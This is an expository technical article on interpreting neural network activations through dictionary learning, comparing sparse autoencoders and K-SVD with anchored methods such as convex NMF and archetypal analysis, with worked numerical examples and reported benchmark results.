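# Features built from real data points: convex and local factor methods for interpreting neural network activations

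## Neural network activations and the dictionaries fitted to them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a set of numbers, called activations, that the next layer takes as its input. In a language model, a layer computes one vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. In an image model, it computes one for every patch of the picture. Here, "activation" means one such vector. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained networks and want to know what these vectors represent. They often start by splitting each one into a weighted sum of a few simpler vectors, called features. Some methods let a feature point in any direction, while others allow only weighted averages of activations the network produced.

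Before any splitting, the activation vectors go into a matrix A, with n rows (one per activation) and d columns. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, build this matrix for a convolutional network, a type of image model whose layers output a grid of positions with d numbers at each. They treat each position as a separate vector and stack the vectors from all their images. The order of the rows no longer matters. The matrix can be very tall. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, ran the 1.28 million ImageNet images through DINOv2, an image model with d = 768, and got more than 250 million rows.

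### From neurons to directions

Each column of A belongs to one neuron, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Anthropic's explainer *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in an older vision model responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes one hypothesised cause, superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must represent several features.

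If individual neurons don't have clear meanings, other directions in activation space may. A direction is a pattern across many neurons, such as a lot of neuron 3, a little of neuron 17 and a negative amount of neuron 40. A single neuron is the special case in which the pattern has only one nonzero entry. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that no operation singles out individual coordinates in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of a language model adds its output, so features there may lie along arbitrary directions. There can also be far more features than neurons. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

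All the methods that follow assume that an activation is approximately a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. Barez and colleagues list a fair number of counterexamples to this linear hypothesis, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces, and they treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings.

### One problem, several sets of constraints

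Let D be a matrix with k rows, each a vector of length d. D is the dictionary and its rows are the atoms. Let Z be a matrix with n rows and k columns, whose row i holds the amounts of each atom that go into activation i. That row is the activation's code. The product ZD is then a reconstruction of A, and the task is to

minimise ||A − ZD||² over Z and D,

where the double bars mean: square every entry of the difference and add them all up (the squared Frobenius norm). Fel and colleagues use this one problem to cover clustering, principal component analysis and the newer autoencoder methods alike.

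Without constraints, the problem does little to determine the atoms. For any solution and any invertible k by k matrix M, replacing D with MD and Z with ZM⁻¹ can change the atoms but leaves the product the same. A dictionary with k = n can also reach zero error by listing all the activations, so that each code has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about a dictionary with infinitely many atoms, which can reconstruct perfectly with one atom at a time and still be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". What counts as a feature therefore depends mostly on the constraints.

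| Method | Constraint on the codes Z | Constraint on the dictionary D |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | each row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere | none |
| PCA | none | atoms have length one and are at right angles to each other |
| NMF | no negative entries | no negative entries |
| Semi-NMF | no negative entries | none |
| Convex NMF | no negative entries | D = WA, with no negative entries in W |
| Sparse autoencoder | an encoder computes them; no negative entries, few non-zero ones | none, apart from a fixed length |

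K-means is a clustering method that assigns each activation exactly one atom. The error is smallest when that atom is the mean of the activations in its cluster, so the atoms are averages of real data, even though the table doesn't list this as a requirement.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the k perpendicular directions that reconstruct the data best. Its codes and atoms can both have negative entries. Collins and colleagues see this as the obstacle to interpreting them, because positive and negative contributions cancel, so a large amount of some component may not show up in the total.

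Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) prevents the cancelling, since atoms can only add. It requires an A without negative entries, which many image networks produce because their layers apply the rectified linear function (ReLU), max(x, 0). Collins and colleagues ran NMF on the deepest convolutional layer of VGG-19, an image classifier, and knew of no earlier attempt to apply it to the activations of a pre-trained network. Reshaping a column of Z to the grid of positions gives a heat map of where one atom is used. On photographs of a gymnast, a single atom covered most of her body. Using two atoms separated her midsection from her limbs, using three also separated her arms from her legs, and a fourth marked the beam. The result is attractive, but it comes from small sets of photographs that each show one subject.

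Barez and colleagues note that the NMF factorisation is unique if every underlying feature appears in a sufficiently pure sample, meaning an activation in which no other feature is present. But language model activations generally have negative entries, and preprocessing to remove them can distort the geometry that researchers wanted to study.

Semi-NMF allows atoms of any sign but keeps the codes nonnegative. Convex NMF also accepts data of any sign, but builds the atoms from the data, using a weight matrix W (k by n) that mixes rows of A. *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) introduced both methods and compared them on a toy data set of seven points with five coordinates each, using two atoms. Singular value decomposition, which gives the best possible fit of that size, left a residual of 0.27940. Semi-NMF left 0.27944, and convex NMF left 0.30877,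 about a tenth more. Convex NMF's atoms were closer to the k-means cluster centres, at a distance of 0.08 compared with 0.53 for semi-NMF, after scaling all atoms to length one. The example is too small to support conclusions about neural networks, but it shows that two methods can fit the same data with rather different atoms, and that constraining D can worsen the fit.

### Sparse autoencoders

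A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that solves the same problem at a scale where the older methods struggle. It has an encoder, which computes the code, and a decoder, which multiplies the code by the dictionary. In the standard version that Gao and colleagues use as their baseline, with an activation a written as a row:

z = ReLU((a − b)E + c)

â = zD + b

E is a d by k matrix of encoder weights, and c adjusts how easily each atom switches on. The encoder subtracts the offset vector b and the decoder adds it back, so strictly speaking the reconstruction is ZD plus a constant. Training adjusts all of these by gradient descent to make ||a − â||² + λ||z||₁ small. Here ||z||₁ is the sum of the code's entries, and λ sets its weight relative to the squared error.

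The penalty pushes most entries of the code to exactly zero, but it also shrinks the remaining entries, even those of features that are clearly present. If the atoms could have any length, the network could lower the penalty without making the codes any sparser, by making all its codes tiny and its atoms very long. To prevent this, the atoms have a fixed length, typically one, as shown in the table.

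The TopK rule needs no penalty, so the loss is just the squared error. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed keeping only the largest values in the hidden layer and setting the rest to zero, and Gao and colleagues applied this to language models. Here K is the number of values kept, since k is already the number of atoms. With five atoms, K = 2 and a raw encoder output of (0.1, 2.3, −0.4, 1.7, 0.9), the code is (0, 2.3, 0, 1.7, 0). The reconstruction is 2.3 times the second atom plus 1.7 times the fourth, plus b. The K largest values could include a negative one. Gao and colleagues found that this almost never happens for reasonable choices of K, but their code applies a ReLU anyway.

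The encoder makes the method fast. Barez and colleagues contrast it with conventional dictionary learning, which runs an optimisation to find the code of each activation, whereas an SAE needs only one matrix multiplication and a cut-off. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million atoms on activations from GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. These are free atoms, meaning that training doesn't tie them to any particular activation and can move each one wherever that lowers the squared error.

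### Hull, cone, span and centring

To tie atoms to the data, we have to specify which combinations of data points are allowed. The three two-dimensional activations P = (4, 1), Q = (1, 4) and R = (4, 4) are enough to show the options.

A convex combination of the points P, Q and R is a weighted average of them, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. Their convex hull is the set of all such combinations, which is the filled triangle with those corners.

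The cone also excludes negative weights but doesn't limit their size. It is the infinite wedge from the origin between the ray through P and the ray through Q. The point (1, 1) is in the cone but outside the triangle. The hull and the cone still contain the same directions, because dividing positive weights by their sum turns the weighted sum into an average that points the same way.

The span allows weights of any sign and size, and here it is the whole plane. It contains P − Q = (3, −3), the direction from Q to P. The cone does not contain P − Q, because no point in it has a negative coordinate.

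Centring means subtracting the mean activation from every activation. The mean of the three points is (3, 3), so they become (1, −2), (−2, 1) and (1, 1). The triangle keeps its shape, but the origin is now inside it, and the cone is the entire plane. For example, twice the first point plus the third gives (3, −3), which was outside the cone before centring. For any centred data, the cone and the span are the same set, because centred points sum to zero. The negative of any point therefore equals the sum of the others, so a negative weight on one point can be replaced by positive weights on the others.

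So a claim that a method keeps its features "within the cone of the data" is hard to interpret without knowing where the origin was. Fel and colleagues standardised each coordinate of their activations, which normally includes centring. Gao and colleagues subtracted from each vector the average of its own coordinates, which does not in general move the mean of the data set to the origin.

### Two uses of convexity

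In this literature, "convex" can refer to either of two constraints, which are easy to confuse. The first constrains how atoms are made from data points, with D = WA, where each row of W is non-negative and sums to one. Every atom then lies in the convex hull of the data, and such an atom is anchored. The second constrains how data points are reconstructed from atoms, with A ≈ ZD, where the rows of Z are likewise non-negative and sum to one. Every reconstruction then lies in the convex hull of the atoms, but the atoms can lie anywhere.

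The triangle shows how anchoring the atoms differs from constraining the codes. If P and Q are the two atoms, both are anchored, and with positive codes of any size, R is exactly 0.8 P + 0.8 Q. If the codes must also sum to one, every reconstruction lies on the segment between P and Q, where the nearest point to R is (2.5, 2.5). If the codes must sum to one but the atoms need not be anchored, the atoms could be (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). These enclose all the data, so each activation is an exact weighted average of them, but none of the three lies in the triangle.

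Convex NMF requires the atoms, but not the data points, to be convex combinations. The algorithm that Ding and colleagues give only keeps W non-negative, which puts the atoms in the cone of the data, but rescaling the codes can compensate for the difference in length. Javadi and Montanari (2019) instead describe NMF as expressing data points as convex combinations of a few "archetypes". Archetypal analysis imposes both constraints. *Archetypal Analysis* (Cutler and Breiman, 1994) models each individual in a data set as a mixture of archetypes, and each archetype as a mixture of individuals. The archetypes tend to lie at what *Archetypal analysis for machine learning and data mining* calls the representative corners of the data.

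Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to anchor atoms to real activations. Fel and colleagues argue for anchoring because a free atom may point in a direction unrelated to anything the network produces, so probing that direction may not engage any real mechanism. With free atoms, small changes in the data or the random starting point can also give a very different dictionary. The argument against anchoring is that real activations may nearly always be mixtures. If a network never represents a dog without also representing the grass around it, every average of its dog activations includes some grass, and the direction for "dog" alone may lie outside the convex hull of the activations. Local sparse coding ties features to data through the codes, by allowing an activation to use only atoms that lie near it. All of these methods raise the question of whether a feature should be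 tied to observed activations, and if so, how tightly.

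## The case for learning feature directions freely

Free atoms make the most sense if networks use superposition, meaning that they fit more features into a layer than it has dimensions. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) points out that exponentially more directions fit if the angles may deviate a little. These directions overlap, so the presence of one feature looks slightly like the presence of others. This interference stays tolerable as long as only a few features are present at a time.

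The main argument for letting training put atoms where no activation lies is that, under superposition, an activation is usually a sum of several features, so a feature need not resemble any whole activation. Learning atoms freely also can't raise the lowest achievable reconstruction error under the same rules for the codes, because free dictionaries include every anchored one.

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are no more features than neurons, and dictionary learning can find interpretable features without superposition, so observing either one doesn't prove the hypothesis.

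### Three features in two dimensions

Take a layer with two neurons and three features, whose directions have length one and are evenly spaced around a circle:

f₁ = (1, 0)

f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

An input with equal amounts of features 1 and 2 gives the activation f₁ + f₂ = (0.5, 0.87), which is 60 degrees away from both f₁ and f₂ and points exactly opposite to f₃. If the features always come in equal pairs, no activation points along any of the three feature directions, so picking typical activations as features would give three mixtures.

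Averaging sometimes undoes the mixing, depending on which pairs of features occur together. The mean of f₁ + f₂ and f₁ + f₃ is (0.5, 0), which is half of f₁, because the vertical parts of f₂ and f₃ cancel and their horizontal parts cancel half of f₁. If features 1 and 3 never occur together, the only activations are (0.5, 0.87) and (−1, 0), and no average of the two has the direction of f₁ or f₃, although a free atom can still take either direction.

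Every point in this plane can be written in exactly one way as a non-negative combination of at most two features. So if we know the three feature directions, we can always work out the amount of each feature, even though there are more features than neurons.

### How K-SVD finds the atoms

In practice nobody knows the directions, so a method has to find atoms and codes together. K-SVD, an algorithm from 2006, alternates between the two. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes both steps and adapts them to neural network activations.

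The coding step holds the atoms fixed and looks for the best code with at most K non-zero entries. Solving this exactly is NP-hard, and every known algorithm can take impractically long in the worst case. Valentin and colleagues use an approximation called matching pursuit. Suppose the atoms are already f₁, f₂ and f₃, K is 2, and the activation is 3f₁ + f₂ = (2.5, 0.87). Its inner products with the three atoms are 2.5, −0.5 and −2. Matching pursuit picks the largest, gives atom 1 the amount 2.5, and subtracts 2.5f₁, which leaves (0, 0.87). The inner product of this remainder with atom 2 is 0.75, so atom 2 gets that amount. The resulting code, (2.5, 0.75, 0), has the right atoms but slightly wrong amounts. Refitting the two amounts together gives the correct values, 3 and 1.

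The update step then improves one atom at a time. For a given atom, K-SVD collects the activations that use it and subtracts what the other atoms contribute to them. It replaces the atom with the direction that best fits these remainders (their first singular vector) and adjusts the corresponding codes. After updating every atom, the algorithm returns to the coding step.

The Stanford AI Lab describes K-SVD as a generalisation of k-means in which a data point can belong to several clusters. But a k-means atom is an average of whole activations, while a K-SVD atom fits what remains of them after the other atoms' contributions are subtracted. If another atom already accounts for the grass in every picture of a dog, the remainders can point towards "dog" even when no activation does.

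### What a one-pass encoder gains and loses

K-SVD was long too slow for this job. Makhzani and Frey gave its slowness as a reason for their own method in 2013, since each round of K-SVD needs a singular value decomposition for every atom. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) saves time by using one learned function instead of a separate search for each activation. Statisticians call this amortised inference, and the resulting loss of accuracy compared with the best possible code is called the *amortisation gap*. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE as an amortised approximation to sparse coding.

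The three-feature example shows where the loss comes from. If the encoder weights equal the atoms, then for the activation 3f₁ + f₂ the encoder computes the same three inner products as before, 2.5, −0.5 and −2. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the code is (2.5, 0, 0) and feature 2 is lost. Matching pursuit found feature 2 only because it subtracted feature 1's contribution before recomputing the inner products.

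Better weights can't fix this for every activation. Let e be the encoder's weight vector for atom 1, whose output should equal the amount of feature 1. When feature 1 occurs alone with amount 1, e·f₁ must equal 1. When features 1 and 2 occur together, each with amount 1, e·f₁ + e·f₂ must also equal 1, so e·f₂ = 0. By the same argument, e·f₃ = 0. In a plane, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both f₂ and f₃, but it gives e·f₁ = 0, which contradicts e·f₁ = 1. Adding a constant offset doesn't help, because the output has to be right for every amount of the feature.

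O'Neill and colleagues prove in general that an encoder that applies one linear map and one ReLU gets some codes wrong whenever there are more features than dimensions and any two features may occur together. This is true even in settings where slower methods recover all the codes.

This is a worst-case result, and O'Neill and colleagues are clear about that. Earlier theorems show that such an encoder can get most codes right if the codes are random and its weights start close to the true dictionary. Makhzani and Frey's own theorem gives a condition under which one pass always selects the right atoms:

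Kμ ≤ (smallest non-zero amount) / (2 × largest amount)

Here μ, the coherence, is the largest absolute inner product between two different unit-length atoms. In the example, Kμ is 1 and the right-hand side is 1/6, so the theorem gives no guarantee. It would rarely give one for a language model either. With 20 atoms in use and the largest amount three times the smallest, μ would have to be at most 1/120. Even a perfectly spread-out dictionary with many more atoms than dimensions has a μ of about 1/√d, which is 1/48 for d = 2,304.

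To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 known features in eight dimensions, with three present at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between its codes and the true ones. When both the codes and the dictionary were unknown, sparse coding, which optimises each code separately, scored more than 10% higher than the SAE. Its dictionary was also about 10% closer to the true one. Replacing the SAE's linear encoder with a small multilayer network (an MLP) improved the dictionary by a similar amount but barely improved the codes. In a larger test with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and known codes, the MLP's lead over the SAE encoder grew slightly.

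Results on a real model were more mixed. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, a language model with d = 768. The SAE had a normalised squared error of 0.061 and used about 36 atoms per activation. The MLP encoder improved on both, with an error of 0.055 and 31 atoms. Sparse coding had a higher error, 0.070, but used only about 19 atoms once tiny values were set to zero. A language model then described each of 500 atoms per method, and a second copy used the description to predict which text would activate the atom. The median score was about 0.6 for the SAE and for sparse coding, and 0.83 for the MLP. So a stronger encoder helped, but solving for each code separately didn't make the features easier to describe. O'Neill and colleagues attribute sparse coding's result to a poorly tuned implementation. They didn't test TopK autoencoders,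 so the size of the gap for newer SAEs is unknown.

### DB-KSVD against sparse autoencoders

Training with an inaccurate encoder could still produce a good dictionary. Valentin and colleagues tested this with DB-KSVD, a faster version of K-SVD that processes activations in batches and updates many atoms in parallel. It fitted 4,096 atoms to 2.6 million activations from Gemma-2-2B, a language model with d = 2,304, in about eight minutes. They estimate that a standard implementation would take more than 30 days.

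Valentin and colleagues compared DB-KSVD with existing SAEs on six metrics from SAEBench, a benchmark suite for language model dictionaries, using 4,096 or 16,384 atoms and K = 20, 40 or 80. With 4,096 atoms, DB-KSVD beat the standard ReLU autoencoder on everything except automated descriptions and one setting of a test for known concepts. It roughly matched newer SAEs, again except on automated descriptions. Many of its atoms were near-duplicates, especially at low K, which the researchers suspect hurt the descriptions. Results were similar for a smaller language model, Pythia-160M.

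For images they used about 1.3 million ImageNet pictures and two sizes of DINOv2, with one activation per picture and 4,096 atoms. The results for K = 32 were:

| Model | Method | Variance explained | Class detection from one atom | Match between description and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S (d = 384) | TopK SAE | 0.812 | 0.915 | 0.723 |
| DINOv2-S (d = 384) | DB-KSVD | 0.875 | 0.851 | 0.817 |
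| DINOv2-B (d = 768) | TopK SAE | 0.794 | 0.932 | 0.797 |
| DINOv2-B (d = 768) | DB-KSVD | 0.817 | 0.893 | 0.802 |

DB-KSVD reconstructs more of the activations, but a single SAE atom is better at picking out an image class. Both dictionaries got their codes from matching pursuit, so the table compares only their atoms and doesn't measure the encoder gap. DB-KSVD had an advantage in reconstruction because it could use the same atom in two opposite directions. About half of its code entries were negative, compared with about 5% for the SAE.

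Valentin and colleagues suggest that two such different algorithms may perform alike because both are close to the theoretical limit. That's possible, but both also assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, so they would share any errors this assumption causes. The theory also doesn't guarantee that the right answer can be found. One sufficient condition for a sparse code to be unique and recoverable is K < ½(1 + 1/μ). With μ at 1/48, this covers at most 24 atoms per activation, so it doesn't cover the settings K = 40 and K = 80.

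### Could a solver be too strong?

In 2023, developers of SAEs for language models saw the weak encoder as partly an advantage. *Towards monosemanticity*, by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, argues in a passage quoted by the Stanford AI Lab that SAEs scale to very large data sets and that iterative methods might be "too strong", recovering features that the network itself can't access. A network doesn't solve NP-hard problems between one layer and the next. If only a long search can extract a feature from an activation, later layers probably don't use it.

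The impossibility proof gives some support to this worry, since a neuron that computes a weighted sum followed by ReLU has the same limits as an SAE encoder and also can't read feature 1 correctly from every mixture. O'Neill and colleagues reply that activations result from many rounds of computation, so a single linear step is too restrictive a model of what the network can read. They also cite the high description scores of the MLP's features. But a feature can be easy to describe without affecting the network, so those scores address only the concern that strong encoders produce unintelligible features.

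### Which features get their own atom

Even a perfect solver may not return one atom per underlying feature, because a different dictionary may minimise its objective. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet under the standard SAE loss, including its penalty on the codes, assuming no encoder gap.

For two atoms at an angle θ, let z₁ and z₂ be their codes and m₂ the mean of z₂. Rescale the second code to (z₂ − m₂)/m₂, so that it equals −1 whenever atom 2 is off. The dictionary can be optimal only if −cos θ lies between the lowest and highest values that this rescaled code takes while atom 1 is off. The same must hold with the atoms swapped. With more atoms, the list of −cos θ values for each atom must lie in the convex hull of the rescaled codes that occur while that atom is off. (This is a hull of codes,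 so it doesn't tie the atoms to activations.)

The condition therefore depends on the range of values one feature takes while another is absent. If two sparse features are independent, each still varies between zero and high values when the other is off, so they meet the condition whatever the angle between their directions. Correlated features can also meet it, as long as enough activations contain one without the other. Two features that are never both absent don't meet it if their directions are similar, and merging them in the dictionary then gives a lower loss.

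Hierarchies cause the most trouble. Suppose "geometry" occurs only when "maths" does. While "maths" is off, the rescaled code for "geometry" is always −1, so the condition holds only if cos θ = 1, which means the two atoms are identical. An optimal dictionary can't keep both. It can instead split "maths" into separate atoms for geometry, topology and so on, or keep a general atom that switches off whenever a more specific one applies (feature absorption).

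This weakens one of the arguments for free atoms. If dogs never appear without grass, "dog" implies "grass" just as "geometry" implies "maths". With perpendicular directions and one unit of each, separate atoms incur a sparsity penalty of 2, while a merged dog-and-grass atom incurs only 1.41. A free atom could point at "dog" alone, but at the optimum it doesn't. Limiting the number of active atoms also favours merging, because it uses one atom instead of two.

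The case for learning atoms freely is stronger when features vary independently but rarely occur alone. If there are thousands of independent features and an activation contains 20 of them on average, only about one activation in 24 million contains exactly one. The uniqueness result for NMF needs such pure samples, but Dorrell's condition doesn't. For perpendicular atoms, the condition holds if, when one atom is off, some weighted average of the other atoms' codes matches their overall mean. Independent features satisfy this. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that training finds the right atoms.

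Dorrell also checked a standard SAE trained on GPT-2 Small's layer 8 activations from web text. He found no violations among about 3,700 frequently used atoms, or 14 million pairs. English Wikipedia also produced none, but French and German Wikipedia, computer code, and activations from other layers all produced some. In French text, for example, an atom for French loan words was active almost everywhere, including whenever a certain grammatical atom was active. So the way an SAE divides activations into features depends on its training data and may stop being optimal when the data change.

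If a dictionary has enough spare atoms, the theory's loss has an optimum in which each activation, after subtracting the offset b, has an atom aligned with it, so even freely learned atoms end up on the data. This is because an aligned atom lowers the penalty. The activation 3f₁ + f₂ incurs a penalty of 4 with the true atoms, but an atom pointing straight at it would need only one code entry, equal to the activation's length of 2.65. Dorrell calls dictionaries that large unrealistic, and TopK autoencoders have no penalty of this kind, but the tendency fits the increasingly fine feature splitting that researchers see as SAEs grow.

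### Atoms that leave the data

The main complaint against free atoms, made by Fel and colleagues, is that they can drift away from anything the network produces. Training constrains the atoms only through the sum ZD. If two atoms nearly always appear together, an error in the direction of one can cancel an error in the other, and few activations include just one of them to correct the error. Nothing determines the direction of an atom that appears in no activation. In the GPT-2 experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, 11% of the SAE's atoms were unused at the end of training, even though the researchers periodically reset such atoms to random directions.

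But an atom's distance from the data isn't enough to tell whether the atom is wrong. In the example where features 1 and 3 are never active together, the true directions f₁ and f₃ both lie outside the cone of the activations. A correct feature can be as far from anything the network produces as an artefact of training is, so telling them apart takes other evidence, such as how changing the feature affects the network's output.

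## The case for building features from data points: convex NMF and archetypal analysis

The weights that define an anchored atom give some evidence of what it means. Since D = WA, atom j is the average of the activations, weighted by row j of W. A researcher can sort that row and look at the images or text behind the largest weights. A free atom has no such row, and researchers usually interpret it from the inputs with the largest codes. Those inputs show where the atom is used but not why training put it in that direction.

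In *Archetypal Analysis for Machine Learning*, Mørup and Hansen (2010) fitted ten atoms to 1,500 papers from a machine learning conference, with each paper represented by how often it used each of 12,419 words. The weights in W showed which papers each atom was built from, and the codes in Z gave each atom's share of each paper.

Anchored atoms also have plausible values. Cutler and Breiman analysed six head measurements from 200 Swiss soldiers. The first four patterns from principal component analysis didn't correspond to any possible head, and some included negative distances between points on the head. An average of real heads can't have negative distances, and it keeps the units of the data. Mørup and Hansen analysed a brain scan, and their three atoms were curves over time, in the correct units, for tissue that binds the tracer strongly, tissue that doesn't bind it, and blood vessels.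 For a network, an anchored atom has a size the network might produce, whereas the usual free atom has length one by convention.

Wedenborg, Hinrich and Mørup (2026), in *Efficient and Generalizable Archetypal Analysis for Discrete Data*, describe the atoms as "extreme yet realizable configurations". This description is convincing for heads but less so for activations, because the average of a dog activation and a car activation lies in the convex hull of the data even if no image produces anything like it. The constraint alone therefore doesn't guarantee that anchored atoms are close to real activations. Fel and colleagues measured the distance for DINOv2, using dictionaries of 2,000 atoms and a score on which lower means closer. Convex NMF scored 0.087, compared with 0.430 for semi-NMF and 0.551 for a TopK autoencoder, so the anchored atoms were much closer to the data.

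### Semi-NMF

Semi-NMF is the simpler of the two methods that Ding and colleagues introduced, and researchers have since applied it to language models. Only its codes are constrained, and the algorithm alternates between two updates. With the codes fixed, ordinary least squares gives the best atoms:

D ← (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀA

With the atoms fixed, the algorithm multiplies every entry of Z by its own factor:

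Zᵢⱼ ← Zᵢⱼ √(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

p = (ADᵀ)⁺ + Z(DDᵀ)⁻

q = (ADᵀ)⁻ + Z(DDᵀ)⁺

For any matrix M, M⁺ keeps the positive entries and sets the others to zero, and M⁻ contains the absolute values of the negative entries and zeros elsewhere, so M = M⁺ − M⁻. This makes p and q non-negative, so multiplying a non-negative code by √(p/q) keeps it non-negative.

The factor also moves each entry in the right direction. Subtracting p from q gives ZDDᵀ − ADᵀ, which is half the gradient of the squared error with respect to Z. If p is larger than q, raising the entry lowers the error, and the factor is above one. If q is larger, the factor is below one and the entry shrinks.

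Suppose the atoms are (2, 2) and (2, −2), the activation is (3, 2) and its current code is (1, 1). The reconstruction is (4, 0), with a squared error of 5. The activation's inner products with the atoms are 10 and 2. Each atom has an inner product of 8 with itself and 0 with the other. The two factors are therefore √(10/8) ≈ 1.12 and √(2/8) = 0.5, and the new code is (1.12, 0.5). The reconstruction becomes (3.24, 1.24), with an error of 0.64. Repeating the update brings the code closer to (1.25, 0.25), which reconstructs the activation exactly.

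A step in the right direction could still be too long. Ding and colleagues rule this out with a surrogate function, which equals the error at the current codes and is at least as large as the error everywhere else. Minimising the surrogate therefore can't raise the error. They construct it so that every entry has a separate term. For an entry with current value h and new value x, this term is, apart from constants,

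q x²/h − 2 p h log x

Setting its derivative to zero gives x = h√(p/q), which is the update above and explains the square root.

The updates may stop at a local minimum, where no small change helps but a very different solution would be better. An entry that reaches zero also stays there, because the updates only multiply it. Ding and colleagues therefore start from a k-means clustering and add 0.2 to every entry of Z, so that none begins at zero.

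### Convex NMF

Convex NMF replaces the free dictionary with D = WA and minimises ||A − ZWA||² over non-negative Z and W. Let G = AAᵀ, the n by n matrix whose entry in row i and column l is the inner product of activations i and l. Both Z and W now use the same kind of update as before, multiplying each entry by √(p/q). For the codes,

p = G⁺Wᵀ + ZWG⁻Wᵀ

q = G⁻Wᵀ + ZWG⁺Wᵀ

and for the weights that build the atoms,

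p = ZᵀG⁺ + ZᵀZWG⁻

q = ZᵀG⁻ + ZᵀZWG⁺

The arguments used for semi-NMF also apply here. All the terms are non-negative, q − p is again half the gradient, and a similar surrogate shows that neither update raises the error. The rows of W may not sum to one, but they can be rescaled afterwards without changing the reconstruction.

The activations appear in these formulas only through their inner products. The squared error shows why, since it expands to

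||A − ZWA||² = tr(G) − 2 tr(ZWG) + tr(ZWGWᵀZᵀ)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In semi-NMF the atoms are separate vectors, so the algorithm needs their coordinates. In convex NMF they are mixtures of activations, so inner products between activations determine every length and angle. Ding and colleagues point out that G can therefore contain some other measure of similarity (a kernel), which allows the method to find nonlinear structure. The atoms then generally have no counterpart among ordinary activation vectors, as Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis*, so a researcher can't inspect them directly.

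K-means is a special case of convex NMF. If every row of Z has a single 1, and every row of W gives equal weight to the members of one cluster, then ZWA replaces each activation with the mean of its cluster. Ding and colleagues nearly reduce convex NMF to k-means by requiring the columns of Z to be perpendicular. Two non-negative columns can be perpendicular only if no activation uses both atoms, so each activation can use only one. Dropping this requirement lets activations combine atoms. Since k-means solutions are still allowed, the best convex NMF solution can't have a higher error than k-means.

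To test whether the extra freedom helps, Ding and colleagues ran the methods on seven labelled data sets, mostly text, and checked how well the largest code for each data point matched its class. Convex NMF was more accurate than k-means on all seven, by between 0.9 and 12.5 percentage points. Semi-NMF was more accurate than convex NMF on all seven, by up to 4.8 points, so anchoring reduced accuracy, though usually not by much. Ding and colleagues also tried making data non-negative by adding a constant, which is an obvious way to handle activations with negative entries. On one data set, this lowered the accuracy of convex NMF from 57% to 53%.

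### Why many of the weights are zero

Sparse weights are important for interpretation. A row of W with 20 large entries gives a researcher 20 examples to look at, but a row with 50 million entries of similar size isn't much help. Ding and colleagues claim that W and Z both tend to be sparse in convex NMF.

In their main argument, they consider activations that are all perpendicular and have length one, so G is the identity matrix and the task is to make ZW as close as possible to the identity. They argue that the atoms in the solution are k individual activations, with zero weight on all the others, and that real data will show a similar tendency, especially along the main directions of variation.

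Picking individual activations is optimal, but so are some other solutions. With k = 1, a single activation and the average of all n activations both leave an error of n − 1. In every optimal solution, each activation contributes to at most one atom and uses at most one atom. The codes are therefore sparse, but an atom may still be an average of many activations.

Their second argument is based on the number of parameters. Convex NMF has 2kn parameters and semi-NMF has kn + kd, so when n is larger than d, convex NMF has more parameters despite being a special case of semi-NMF. Ding and colleagues conclude that some of the parameters must be zero, but they could also be redundant, with many choices of W giving the same atoms. Carathéodory's theorem gives a firmer limit, because it shows that any point in the convex hull of data with d coordinates can be written as a weighted average of at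 most d + 1 data points. For DINOv2, 769 activations out of 250 million are therefore always enough for one atom, though an algorithm may find a different average that uses many more.

In the experiments, between 49% and 64% of the code entries in convex NMF were non-zero, compared with 82% to almost 100% in semi-NMF. Sparse autoencoder codes are far sparser, typically with a few dozen non-zero entries out of thousands. To get codes that sparse, Fel and colleagues had to add a penalty on Z. Ding and colleagues reported the percentages of non-zero entries only for Z, so their results on larger data sets don't show how sparse W was.

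### Archetypal analysis

Archetypal analysis adds the same constraint to the codes:

minimise ||A − ZWA||², where Z and W have no negative entries and every row of each sums to one

The names can be confusing because some researchers use "convex NMF" for this stricter method, as De Handschutter, Gillis and colleagues (2019) do in *Near-Convex Archetypal Analysis*.

Cutler and Breiman fit the model by alternately updating the codes and the atoms. With the atoms fixed, each activation's code gives the point in the atoms' convex hull closest to that activation. Finding the code is a least-squares problem with only k unknowns and no local minima that aren't global.

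The algorithm then updates the atoms one at a time. For atom j, it takes each activation that uses the atom, subtracts the contributions of the other atoms, and divides by the activation's code for atom j. The result is where atom j would have to be to reconstruct that activation perfectly. The algorithm averages these positions, weighting each by the square of its code, and moves the atom to the point in the data's convex hull closest to this average. Finding that point is again a least-squares problem without local minima, but with n unknowns, one for each activation.

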